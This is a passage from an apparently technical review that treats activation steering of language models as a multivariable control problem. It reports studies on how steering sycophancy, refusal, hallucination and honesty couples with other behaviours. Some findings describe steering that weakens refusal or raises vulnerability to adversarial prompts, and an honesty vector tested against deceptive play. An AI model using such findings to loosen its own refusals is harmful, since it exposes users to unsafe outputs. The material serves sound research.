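The condition number is about 14 (the singular values are about 52 and 3.7), which indicates the same weakness. Lowering both scores together is easy, but lowering sycophancy while raising warmth, as a therapy assistant needs, is hard. Part of the 14 comes from the choice of units. Making the unit of warmth strength 11.6 times larger would reduce the condition number to 1.9, but a strength of 1 is already the end of the usable range, so one of these larger units would be far outside that range.

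These calculations rest on uncertain numbers. Ogasawara and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, but it was probably 200, since the scores come in steps of half a point. With 200 questions and independent runs, the 4.5-point warmth gain has a standard error of about 4.8 points, and a drop of 5 points in that gain would make G singular. The −0.5 has a standard error of about 3.6, and moving it by that much in either direction gives relative gains from 0.55 to 2.6. These standard errors are probably too high, because using the same questions in every run usually makes differences more precise. The 35-point loss of warmth is far larger than the noise, and it is visible in the gain matrix itself.

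The joint run raises another problem. Because of the 6-point interaction on the sycophancy score, the gains look different to someone who starts with both vectors on and switches off one at a time:

G = [−33, 5.5; −36, 3.5]

The relative gain is now −1.4, so from this starting point, restoring the warmth lost by steering harder against sycophancy would bring back more sycophancy than the extra steering removed. The same four runs give a reassuring relative gain at one setting and a disqualifying one at another. The 6-point interaction is only about one standard error from zero, so we cannot tell from these data which is closer to the truth.

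### Where the analogy strains

Behavior scores have floors and ceilings. Ogasawara and colleagues explain the warmth vector's tiny effect on sycophancy by noting that the sycophancy score was already nearly saturated. This is plausible, since the same vector raised sycophancy by 5.5 points once the score had fallen to 46. The −0.5 in the gain matrix may therefore hide a real cross-effect. Converting the scores to log-odds partly corrects for the ceiling, but only changes the relative gain from 0.91 to 0.87 and does not remove the interaction. Measuring the gains near the scores at which the assistant will operate is safer.

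A steering vector's effect depends on the prompt, whereas a valve has roughly the same effect from one hour to the next. Azizi and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard steering vectors pushed behavior the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. The average gain can be positive even when many prompts respond this way, and using one strength for all prompts cannot correct each one. Measuring separate gains for different kinds of prompts is difficult. When Ong and colleagues compared two halves of their data for Gemma-3-4B, the context-specific parts of the gains had a correlation of only 0.28, while the average gains were much more reproducible.

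Straight lines fit the data in that study tolerably well. A statistical test rejected linearity for 12% to 23% of the prompt-level fits, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and the curvature was small. The study used only steering strengths at which the text stayed coherent, and each run used one vector, so it did not test interactions between vectors.

The gauges used to measure each behavior are a weaker point. Ong and colleagues treat their judge's ratings as valid rankings but not as a calibrated scale, so the step from 1 to 2 may be larger or smaller than the step from 3 to 4. This doesn't affect the relative gains for very small changes in strength, because stretching the scale multiplies a whole row of G by the same factor, which cancels. For large changes, the distortion doesn't cancel. A judge can also confuse two behaviors, which would create a cross-effect in the measurement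 that isn't in the model. Answer choices have a similar weakness. In the warmth data, the very warm answer was longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of cases, so a vector that made the model prefer short answers would seem to make it colder.

A plant usually has about as many controls as measurements that matter. Ong and colleagues tracked 67 behaviors, but only 47 to 52 of their vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed the behavior they targeted. With k strengths, an operator can hold at most k scores at chosen values, so "all other outputs held constant" can't apply to all 67 behaviors. *Multivariable Feedback Control* extends the relative gain array to such cases with a pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix isn't square. If every entry in a behavior's row of the extended array is small, the available inputs can't control that behavior. It may be simpler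 to choose a few scores to hold and watch the rest for unacceptable changes.

The largest difference is that most steering has no feedback. Its strengths stay fixed throughout a run, even when a score drifts. The warnings about instability that come with a negative relative gain or Niederlinski index therefore apply to the person or program that keeps retuning the model, not to the model itself. Some recent methods do borrow feedback from process control. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2025) proposes one, but its feedback signal is the steering vector, not a behavior score.

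Another option is to drop the linear model and estimate directly which outputs can be reached. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) do this for dialogues with generative models in *GenCtrl*, with error guarantees that hold for any nonlinear system with bounded outputs. They found that controllability was fragile and depended heavily on the experimental setting. This is a reason for caution about any single gain matrix, though their experiments used dialogue, not steering vectors.

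### A protocol for measuring the gains

An engineer who wants a gain matrix for a particular assistant has to vary the strengths jointly and track the uncertainty. The following procedure combines steps from the studies above.

1. Choose the scores to control, no more than the number of vectors, and decide how large an error in each is tolerable. Add any scores that only need watching. Use the same prompts at every setting. For refusal, include several phrasings of each request: in the pilot runs of *Look Before You Steer* (2026), phrasing alone moved the refusal rate by 3 to 4 points.

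2. Find the usable range with all the vectors on together, not one at a time. *Look Before You Steer* excludes collapsed answers before computing the score. It is worth reporting the share of excluded answers as well, because otherwise a vector that ruins half the output is scored only on the half that survived.

3. Run a grid of joint strengths. For two vectors, five strengths each gives 25 settings, or 5,000 answers with 200 prompts. Include zero, and both signs if the assistant may need them. A full grid for five vectors would take 3,125 settings, so it makes more sense to sample combinations at random, as Ma and colleagues did.

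4. Fit the additive formula and the second-order formula to some of the settings and compare their predictions on the others. With k vectors, the second-order formula has (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 coefficients per score, which is 6 for two vectors and 21 for five. Too few settings make the larger model useless. Ma and colleagues had 137 coefficients to fit. With 160 combinations, the pairwise model ranked the held-out combinations better than the additive one in only 9 of 18 cases, while with 224 it did so in all 18. By that standard, five vectors need at least 35 settings or so, and more if the scores are noisy.

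5. Compute G at the strengths the assistant will use, including the contribution from H, and derive the relative gains and the other measures from that matrix. Next to them, list the strengths needed to reach the target scores. In the warmth example, the required strength gave a clearer warning than the relative gain did.

6. Put bootstrap intervals on everything. This means drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's answers at all settings together, then refitting the formula and recomputing G and the array. Repeating this 1,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each gain.

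When G is nearly singular, the relative gains can jump between large positive and large negative values across resamples, so the interval holding the middle 95% may span values that almost no resample produced. The share of resamples in which the determinant or a diagonal gain changes sign is more informative than that interval. If that share is more than a few percent, the engineer should not choose pairings or compute a decoupler from the array.

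Interactions take the most data to estimate. In a two-by-two experiment like the one on sycophancy and warmth, it would take about 1,900 questions to put a 6-point interaction three standard errors from zero, again treating the runs as independent. Sharing questions between runs and fitting a whole grid should both reduce that number. Before relying on the fitted formula, the engineer should also run fresh prompts with the exact combination they plan to use and compare the scores with the prediction.

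## How widely does steering one behavior change others?

An engineer can measure the gains for two or three behaviors by hand, but a steering vector may also change behaviors that nobody thought to score. Ong and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on this. They steered toward one behavior at a time and scored 67 behaviors each time. Between a third and a half of the possible effects on other behaviors were statistically significant. Most were small, and much of their total size came from a single pattern, in which the model elaborates more or less.

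### Scoring 67 behaviors at once

The behaviors range from giving examples and asking clarifying questions to writing secure code and refusing risky requests. Ong and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector for each behavior from about 50 pairs of prompts. They added each vector at one layer near the middle of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

If an "empathy" vector doesn't make a model more empathetic, its effect on refusal can't show how steering empathy affects refusal. The study therefore included a vector only if it moved its own behavior's score in the intended direction on at least one set of prompts and never moved it significantly in the wrong direction on another. The study still measured the behaviors whose vectors failed this check, to see whether steering other behaviors changed them.

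Such a check seems unavoidable. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested vectors for 50 behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, steering worked about as well as prompting, with an average trait score of 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9 for prompting. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. They hoped to predict steering's success from how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples were, but the correlation was −0.045.

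The range of steering strengths tested matters just as much. Bas and Novak found that a trait's score rises with steering strength, peaks at a low or moderate strength and then falls, while coherence and relevance fall throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 across their trials, compared with about 88 for prompted models. A straight line fitted across such a range would understate a vector's effect on the behavior it targets, and the general breakdown of the text would look like dozens of separate effects on other behaviors.

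Ong and colleagues avoided this by finding, for each vector, the widest range of strengths over which every sampled answer passed two checks. The unsteered model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts a text) could rise by at most 20%, and the answer could not be too repetitive. They then used five evenly spaced strengths from the negative end of this range to the positive end. A later check showed that they had used strengths 2.5 times too high for three of the Gemma-3-4B vectors, but these vectors contributed only 3% of that model's total cross-effects.

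A cross-effect can only appear on prompts where the affected behavior could occur; for example, no vector will change the refusal rate much on questions that no model would refuse. The prompts therefore came from six sets of 16: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding tasks, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing, and borderline-harmful requests. Each entry in the matrix averages over all six sets, so a cross-effect that occurs only on coding prompts, for example, appears at about a sixth of its size on those prompts.

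The experiment required about 128,000 answers per model. For each pair of behaviors, Ong and colleagues calculated up to 96 slopes, one per prompt, and used a t-test to check whether their average differed from zero. With more than 3,000 entries to test, the usual 5% threshold would produce over 150 false positives if no real effects existed. They instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%.

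### How many cross-effects, and how large

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Cross-effects tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median significant change (four-point scale) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant changes above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

On average, a vector changed 22 to 33 of the 66 other behaviors. The number varied widely between vectors. On Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative (offering suggestions the user didn't ask for) changed 36 other behaviors, while steering for detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

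The table shows changes over a vector's whole range, from its most negative strength to its most positive. Turning a vector up from zero produces about half that change, a median of roughly 0.1 points. An operator might not notice one change of that size but could well notice thirty at once. The largest changes are hard to miss, as when steering Gemma-3-4B to give clear explanations of its policies raised initiative by 1.09 points over the full range and made advertising copy 0.89 points less punchy.

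The share of significant pairs depends partly on the size of the study. The smallest change the study could reliably detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points, so a larger one would probably find more cross-effects, most of them tiny. The sizes of the effects are more useful to an operator than the number of significant pairs.

Two checks suggest that the effects are real. Steering along random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength changed scores by only about 0.007 points, although this control covered just a few cases. Ong and colleagues also rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts. The entries ranked similarly in the two matrices (correlations of 0.73 to 0.86), and nearly all of the 100 largest had the same sign in both.

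Some behaviors change no matter which behavior the engineer steers. Which behavior is measured alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of the changes, whereas which behavior is steered explains only 5% to 15%. An engineer who wants to watch only a few scores could start with these behaviors, whichever steering vector is in use.

### One pattern and a handful of others

Suppose each vector has one number for how much it makes the model elaborate, and each behavior has one for how strongly its score responds to elaboration. Multiplying the two gives a predicted cross-effect for every pair. With the best-fitting numbers, these predictions account for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. Vectors at one end of the elaboration scale increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and vectors at the other end produce short, punchy answers that stick to the question.

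The pattern could be an artifact if the judge gave longer answers higher marks on many behaviors. Ong and colleagues found that in unsteered text, the largest pattern among the same 67 scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so the scores don't normally rise and fall together. They also found that removing the judge's usual response to length from every score did not weaken the pattern. However, a vector's place in the pattern still correlates at 0.93 or more with how much it lengthens the answers. The vectors seem to change how much content the answers contain, which in turn affects the judge's scores.

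To count how many patterns matter, they used the participation ratio. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix, the ratio is

PR = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

Four equal singular values give a ratio of 4, and a single nonzero one gives 1. When the nonzero values are unequal, the ratio falls between 1 and the number of them. For example, values of 3, 1 and 1 give 121/83, or about 1.5. The ratio can be read as the number of equally strong patterns that would concentrate the variance to the same degree.

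The ratio is 4.6, 4.8 and 4.9 for the three models. Randomly shuffling the entries of each matrix raises it to between 23 and 26, so the cross-effects are far more organized than they would be by chance.

These counts and the 64% come from different versions of the matrix. Before computing the counts, Ong and colleagues put every behavior's column on the same scale so that a few very sensitive behaviors could not dominate. Without this scaling, the ratio is only about 2.3. With it, the ratio is 4.6, and the largest pattern can account for at most about 47% of the variance, because a larger share would make the ratio lower. When every behavior counts equally, the matrix is therefore somewhat less one-sided than the 64% suggests.

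### What few dimensions mean for control

Ong and colleagues aimed to forecast side effects, so the conclusions about control in this part are inferences from their numbers. Their matrix is the transpose of the gain matrix G but has the same singular values and condition number. They scale each effect to the full usable range of its vector, which is close to the scaling that process engineers recommend before computing singular values.

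The main pattern accounts for 64% of the variance. The remaining 36% has a participation ratio of about 6.6, so it behaves as if it were spread over six or seven patterns with about 5.5% each. Singular values are proportional to the square root of variance, so each of these patterns is about √(64/5.5), or 3.4, times weaker than the main one. Moving the scores along one of them takes 3.4 times as much combined steering strength for the same total change.

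Controlling all the behaviors separately would be much harder. The condition number of a 52-by-52 matrix would be 9.5 even if the remaining variance were spread evenly over the other 51 patterns. The variance is far from even, so the true number must be higher.

On Gemma-3-4B, the vector for minimal answers lowers initiative by 0.90 points and example-giving by 0.92 points over its full range. Turning this vector down would raise both scores, so an operator can't use it to get more suggestions without also getting more examples. The operator would need to add one vector that encourages elaboration, subtract another, and rely on the small difference between them. With the extra strength this requires, both vectors soon reach the limits beyond which the text deteriorates.

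Industrial engineers face the same choice when two outputs respond almost identically. *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning* (O'Connor, Siang and Elnawawi, 2022) describes one remedy: adjusting the gains in the controller's model until the two responses are exactly proportional, so that the controller no longer controls them separately. An operator could similarly treat initiative, examples and explanation depth as one setting.

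Steering controls more than elaboration. Between 43% and 50% of the significant cross-effects owe more to the other patterns than to the main one, and 80% to 85% keep their sign when Ong and colleagues remove the main pattern. But the remaining effects are small, with a median of 0.08 to 0.14 points over a vector's full range. The singular values also suggest that the other patterns are weak, so an operator can use them for small adjustments but probably not for large ones.

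How easily one behavior can be changed without affecting others also depends on the behavior and the model. On the two Gemma models, the main pattern accounts for only about 40% of the squared size of the significant cross-effects on four core safety behaviors, compared with 60% on Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's refusal strictness is also among the scores that respond most to elaboration. It may therefore be easier on Gemma than on Qwen to change how readily the model refuses without changing how much it writes.

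### When two behaviors push in opposite directions

On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward uncertainty disclosure makes it less thorough. Among pairs where both cross-effects are significant, 18% to 26% show this kind of reversal, with effects of opposite sign (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). A stricter test of both signs at once confirmed all 39 reversals in the first model, 89 of the 90 with enough data in the second, and 46 of the 53 in the third. No symmetric measure, such as the angle between the two steering vectors, can predict a reversal.

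Reversals, where a pair's two cross-effects have opposite signs, are also evidence that patterns other than the main one contribute to the effects. If every effect were a vector's number times a behavior's number, the product of a pair's two cross-effects would equal the product of its two self-effects (each vector's effect on its own behavior). The study kept only vectors with positive self-effects, so both products would be positive and the cross-effects would always share a sign.

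A reversal helps with control in one respect. When the self-effects are positive and the cross-effects have opposite signs, the determinant of the pair's matrix is the sum of two positive numbers, so the matrix can never be singular. The fraction g₁₂g₂₁/(g₁₁g₂₂) in the formula for the relative gain is also negative, so the relative gain lies between 0 and 1. If the cross-effects instead share a sign, the matrix can be singular, and the relative gain is either above 1 or negative. Its magnitude becomes very large as g₁₂g₂₁ approaches g₁₁g₂₂.

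In practice, the problem with a reversal is overshoot. Suppose the operator turns up thoroughness and then turns down the uncertainty vector to restore the original level of disclosure. Turning that vector down makes the model even more thorough, so the operator has to turn thoroughness back down. Repeated adjustments swing above and below the target, and they settle only if the relative gain is above 0.5, meaning that the product of the cross-effects is smaller in magnitude than the product of the self-effects. This holds for two vectors and two scores. When the operator also holds a third score constant, the signs of two cross-effects no longer determine the relative gain.

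### Narrower studies point both ways

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, found much stronger coupling, but among categories of a single behavior. They divided refusal into topics such as copyright and deception. For each topic, they found two directions in the activations and removed (ablated) both, rather than adding them. They scored responses by the difference between the log-probabilities of "REFUSE" and "COMPLY".

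In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, removing a topic's directions changed that topic's score by 3.1 to 5.0 on average and the other topics' scores by almost as much, 3.0 to 4.7. Removing random directions changed the scores by only about 0.02.

Their matrices for a second set of harmful requests, which covers eight topics, show this especially clearly. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the directions for sexual content lowered the refusal score by 3.7 to 4.2 on every topic, including cybercrime and disinformation. A calculation from the published matrices for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B shows that equal shifts across all eight topics account for more than 98% of the matrices' total squared size. The eight interventions therefore act as one control over the general tendency to refuse.

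This is partly due to the measurement, since all eight scores are based on the choice between the same two words. It still matters to anyone who wants to relax refusals about copyright, say, without relaxing them about violence. The overlap between two topics' directions only weakly predicted the size of the effect (pooled rank correlation 0.24). Sharma and colleagues suggest that directions close to the model's decision to refuse or comply have wider effects, but in several of the larger models they report stronger effects from directions farther away.

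In one study of summarization, steering one property at moderate strengths rarely changed the others. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters for topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability as they summarized conversations, news and scientific papers. Of the 12 possible cross-effects among these properties, they report only one at moderate strengths, compared with the four to six expected if a third to a half of the pairs were coupled, as in the larger survey. Steering toward toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering sentiment did not noticeably change toxicity, so a relative gain array would miss this one-way coupling.

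Several differences could explain the gap. Braun and colleagues looked for meaningful shifts in classifier scores, whereas the larger survey tested for small average slopes, so a change of a tenth of a point might count in the survey but not in their study. Toxicity was close to zero in the unsteered summaries, so no vector could visibly lower it. The task probably mattered too, because each prompt asked for a fixed number of sentences and the software capped the length. This left little room for a model to elaborate, and elaboration is the main pattern in the larger survey. If this explanation is right, steering should have fewer side effects in an assistant with a narrow, fixed format than in an open-ended one, but nobody appears to have tested this directly.

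Text quality again limited how strongly the model could be steered. Above a strength of about 2, or 1 for toxicity, the summaries became repetitive and all the scores began to shift unpredictably. An engineer who measured cross-effects only at those strengths would conclude that steering any one behavior changes all the others.

### Where the couplings might come from

When Ong and colleagues predicted each vector's side effects from the similarity of the behaviors' written definitions, the predictions barely correlated with the measurements (0.07 to 0.10). Some cross-effects do seem to follow from what the words mean. For instance, a thorough answer is likely to contain examples. The behaviors with the widest effects differed from one model to the next.

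Couplings between behaviors may also come from training data. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately created couplings by training two models on 1,000 documents about a fictional character, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The documents alone had almost no effect on behavior. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models only to explain science like a rubber duck, the models also began urging users to let their friendships fade. Across three characters, the second behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to elicit it. The same fine-tuning never produced it in models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

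Couplings also formed between behaviors that never appeared in the same document. One set of documents paired the duck style with discouraging friendships, and another paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. Fine-tuning on the duck style alone then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers.

Most of these experiments used fine-tuning, but Hahm and colleagues report that prompting or activation steering can also bring out the hidden behavior. When prompts mentioned only the first behavior, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. A steering vector might therefore cause a side effect that appears nowhere in the examples used to build it, so checking those examples for mixed traits would not reveal it. A gain matrix measured on one model might also miss this side effect in another model with different training data.

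## How are honesty, refusal and sycophancy coupled?

The evidence is patchy but suggests some coupling between honesty, refusal and sycophancy. Lowering refusal tends to make a model more sycophantic. Steering against sycophancy can make a model less willing to agree with true statements, and training against it can make a model ignore good evidence. No published study appears to have steered all three behaviors together and reported how steering each one affected the other two.

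### Three things that people call honesty

A model is truthful when its statements are true, and honest when its statements match its beliefs. A model that repeats a popular misconception it believes is honest but not truthful. Hallucination is a separate failure, in which the model produces a claim that nothing in its input or training supports, or contradicts a document that the user supplied.

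TruthfulQA measures truthfulness with 817 questions about common misconceptions. MASK measures honesty by instructing models to lie about things they know.

The clearest success so far is with honesty in the strict sense. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built a vector from 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and then either admitted it or covered it up. In Llama-3.3-70B, this vector raised the MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% with one method and to 75.5% with another. Both methods leave a token alone if its activation already looks honest. In Among Us, a game in which two impostors have to deceive the other players, using the vector to steer the impostors toward honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with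 one method and to 80% with the other.

The first method scored higher but damaged Llama's general capabilities, which the second largely preserved. Herbster and colleagues leave refusal and sycophancy to future work, so an operator who used this vector would have to measure its effects on both.

### How SteeringSafety measures side effects

The broadest evidence on refusal and hallucination comes from SteeringSafety, a benchmark by Siu and colleagues. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce one of five behaviors at a time: refusal, two kinds of hallucination, and two kinds of social bias. They tried five steering methods and used 18 datasets to score the results on nine safety perspectives.

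The nine perspectives are the five targets plus social behaviors, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgment. The four social behaviors are sycophancy, brand bias, claims to have human traits and attempts to prolong the conversation. Truthfulness falls under epistemic integrity, and moral judgment falls under normative judgment.

For a dataset with score y before steering and y′ after it, the benchmark defines effectiveness as follows:

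effectiveness = mean of (y′ − y)/(1 − y), over the target's datasets

This is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 gives 0.5, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 gives only 0.17. Entanglement is the root-mean-square of the raw changes in all the other scores. If one of 16 other scores falls by 40 points and the rest don't change, entanglement is 10 points, the same as if all 16 had changed by 10, though an operator would care a great deal about the difference.

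Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement to compare methods. Because they rescale only effectiveness, this ratio favors targets where the model already did well. One method had a ratio above 7 for bias on two models, although no method closed even 20% of the remaining gap on bias.

### Lowering refusal

Refusal was the easiest target to change, with the two best methods reaching over 50% effectiveness on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering it also had the most widespread side effects, substantially changing every other score except the one for a set of expert-level exam questions.

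Steering damaged social behaviors most consistently, and it made sycophancy significantly worse. The benchmark's reported drop of up to 76% is for social behaviors as a group, not sycophancy alone. Refusing and disagreeing are both ways of saying no to a user, which may be why they weaken together. Siu and colleagues hypothesize more generally that models represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so changing one feature disturbs others, but they don't claim to have tested this.

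The effect on moral judgment depended much more on the model. Lowering refusal reduced scores on a test of short ethical dilemmas by up to 26%. The drop was severe for Llama-3.1-8B but almost zero for Qwen-2.5-7B.

These results don't show how increasing refusal affects other behaviors. Siu and colleagues didn't test this, partly because adding a refusal vector is known to make models refuse everything, and partly because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts. It would be a guess to assume that increasing refusal simply reverses the sign of the measured cross-effects.

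Some operators instead find that their model refuses too many harmless requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested steering as a way to reduce this over-refusal. The steered models often still refused plainly harmful requests, so they would have passed an ordinary safety check. But they became consistently more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, even when the vectors were designed to preserve refusal of harmful requests. An operator therefore needs at least two refusal scores, one for plain requests and one for adversarial ones.

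### Steering against hallucination

Hallucination was much harder to steer. For claims with no support in the prompt or the training data, two methods improved accuracy by roughly 50% on Llama-3.1-8B, but no method helped much on Gemma-2-2B or the Qwen models. Steering worked better on answers that contradict a supplied document, though only on some models.

When steering did reduce hallucination, the side effects were usually small, with some strange exceptions. Steering against document-related hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Across models, the shifts ranged from 28% leftward to 25% rightward. The same steering also made Llama-3.1-8B partly willing to answer harmful requests, more openly biased and worse at moral judgment, even in a setup that applied the vector only to selected prompts.

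Two vectors for the same target can also have different cross-effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, Siu and colleagues steered against unsupported claims with one vector built from multiple-choice pairs and another built from the direction in which the activations varied most. The first increased document-related hallucination, while the second reduced it. A gain matrix is therefore valid only for the vectors used to measure it, and an engineer who rebuilds the "hallucination" vector has to measure its row of cross-effects again.

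### Sycophancy and truthfulness

An early experiment suggested that sycophancy and untruthfulness share a direction in a model's activations. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (2023) describes a vector built from 5,000 pairs of answers to opinion questions, where one answer in each pair agreed with the user's apparent views and the other did not. In the base model Llama-2-7B, adding the vector lowered scores on TruthfulQA and subtracting it raised them. TruthfulQA questions don't include a user's opinion, so the vector seemed to affect more than deference. But the first scored comparison covered only 200 questions, and one commenter suggested that random vectors might also push a model from the popular answer to the true one.

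Later work on chat models found less overlap. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied a narrow form of sycophancy, in which a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user expresses doubt without giving a reason. They steered a small set of attention heads, the units that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones.

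Steering reduced the share of correct answers that the models abandoned, from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B. The accuracy of their first answers hardly changed, going from 51.8% to 51.2% in Llama and from 52.4% to 54.8% in Gemma. Conversely, a truthfulness vector improved Gemma's accuracy but did little to stop it from abandoning correct answers.

These tests were small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, and each model answered about half of them correctly before steering. With so few questions, Gemma's 6-point drop has a standard error of about 7 points and could easily be chance. Llama's 27-point drop is too large to be chance, but steering the same kind of component in random directions also caused a 9-point drop. The apparent lack of a cross-effect on Gemma is equally uncertain, because a change of several points would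 be hard to detect.

### Flattery, false agreement and true agreement

"Sycophancy" covers several behaviors that may need separate controls. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished three behaviors. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim even though it can give the right answer. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. Praise is flattery of the user, whether or not the user's claim is true. Their main experiments used only simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model answered correctly when no user had offered an opinion.

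They steered one behavior at a time and measured how much all three changed. Each cell below gives the change in the steered behavior, followed by the larger of the changes in the other two. Both are in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Steered behavior | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
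| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The model's starting scores limited how well the experiment could test whether these controls are nearly independent, as they appear to be. Before steering, the model agreed with essentially every true claim and almost no false ones. If the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model agree with everything, agreement with false claims would rise, while agreement with true claims, already at its maximum, would stay the same. Likewise, a vector that made the model disagree with everything would reduce genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near zero. A single control over agreement could therefore produce much of the pattern in the first two rows.

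Two other results count against that explanation. Vennemeyer and colleagues could still steer a behavior after removing the directions for the other two, which shouldn't work if both kinds of agreement used a single direction. They also tested harder questions from TruthfulQA, on which the unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, so its sycophancy could rise or fall. On these questions, the sycophantic-agreement vector changed its target 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behavior, and the genuine-agreement vector 2.9 times as much. The two kinds of agreement are probably separable, but less cleanly than the table suggests.

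The case for treating praise separately is stronger, because steering toward sycophantic agreement barely increased praise even though it had room to rise. An operator who reduces false agreement should not expect praise to go away as well.

The controlled experiments raised sycophantic agreement, whereas the operator wants to lower it. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested lowering it by presenting both sides of each topic. For example, the user prefers cats to dogs in one conversation and dogs to cats in another. A model that agrees with both users is deferring to them. On seven topics of this kind, Llama-3-8B agreed 93% of the time, and steering cut that agreement by 89%.

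The same vector cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Agreement with those statements had started at 96%, so a difference in starting levels can't explain why it fell less. An evaluation with only false statements would have missed this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

Much of the difference between Buchan's result and the cleaner separation above probably comes from how the vector was built. Buchan subtracted the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement, so the vector contains whatever all agreement has in common. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted false agreement with everything else, including true agreement. The layer may also matter, because Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that early layers represent agreement in general and only later ones distinguish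 true agreement from false. Steering at a later layer might not fix this, though, since Buchan's method had almost no effect at layer 24.

### Yielding to pressure and learning from evidence

A good assistant should keep its answer when a user merely insists, and change it when the user is right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured these two behaviors separately in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using four datasets. They defined yielding as the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the user suggests a wrong one without evidence, and updating as the share of wrong answers that it corrects after reading a passage that supports the right one.

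The first method was preference training, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another. Training against yielding reduced it in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12, at least one measure of updating got worse. Some of these losses were only a point or two, but the worst was on a fact-checking dataset, where Llama-3.1-8B's yielding fell by 32.9 points and its updating by as much as 53.7. Training for both goals at once helped, though a trade-off remained in 7 of the 16 combinations.

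The researchers then tried steering, on TruthfulQA only. They tested 36 setups, combining four models, three places to intervene and three goals. A setup counted as selective if yielding did not rise and updating improved both when the evidence came as a reference note and when the user presented it as an opinion. Five setups were selective, and the number rose to ten after the researchers orthogonalized the yielding and updating vectors.

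In the attention heads of Llama-3.2-3B, steering against yielding with the original vectors reduced yielding by 11.1 points, but it also reduced updating by 2.7 points with the note and 5.3 points with the user's opinion. With orthogonalized vectors, yielding fell by 13.3 points, while updating rose by 1.3 points with the note and fell by 2.7 points with the user's opinion. The steering was better but still not selective. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of selective setups fell from two to one.

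The doubling from five to ten is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test set had 120 questions and a setup could qualify by correcting one more answer in each updating condition. The best setup for Qwen3-8B did no better than this minimum and left yielding unchanged. Before steering, evidence also corrected a smaller share of wrong answers on TruthfulQA than on any other dataset (7% to 17%), so steering could not reduce updating by much.

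Ma, Zou and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the two behaviors relying on shared parts of the model. Of the 50 neurons most involved in each behavior on TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 were the same, depending on the model. The two steering vectors also pointed in similar directions, though part of that similarity may come from how the researchers built them. They computed each vector by comparing a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that doesn't, so both vectors include any effect a follow-up message has on the activations regardless of its content.

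### Do the sycophancy findings conflict?

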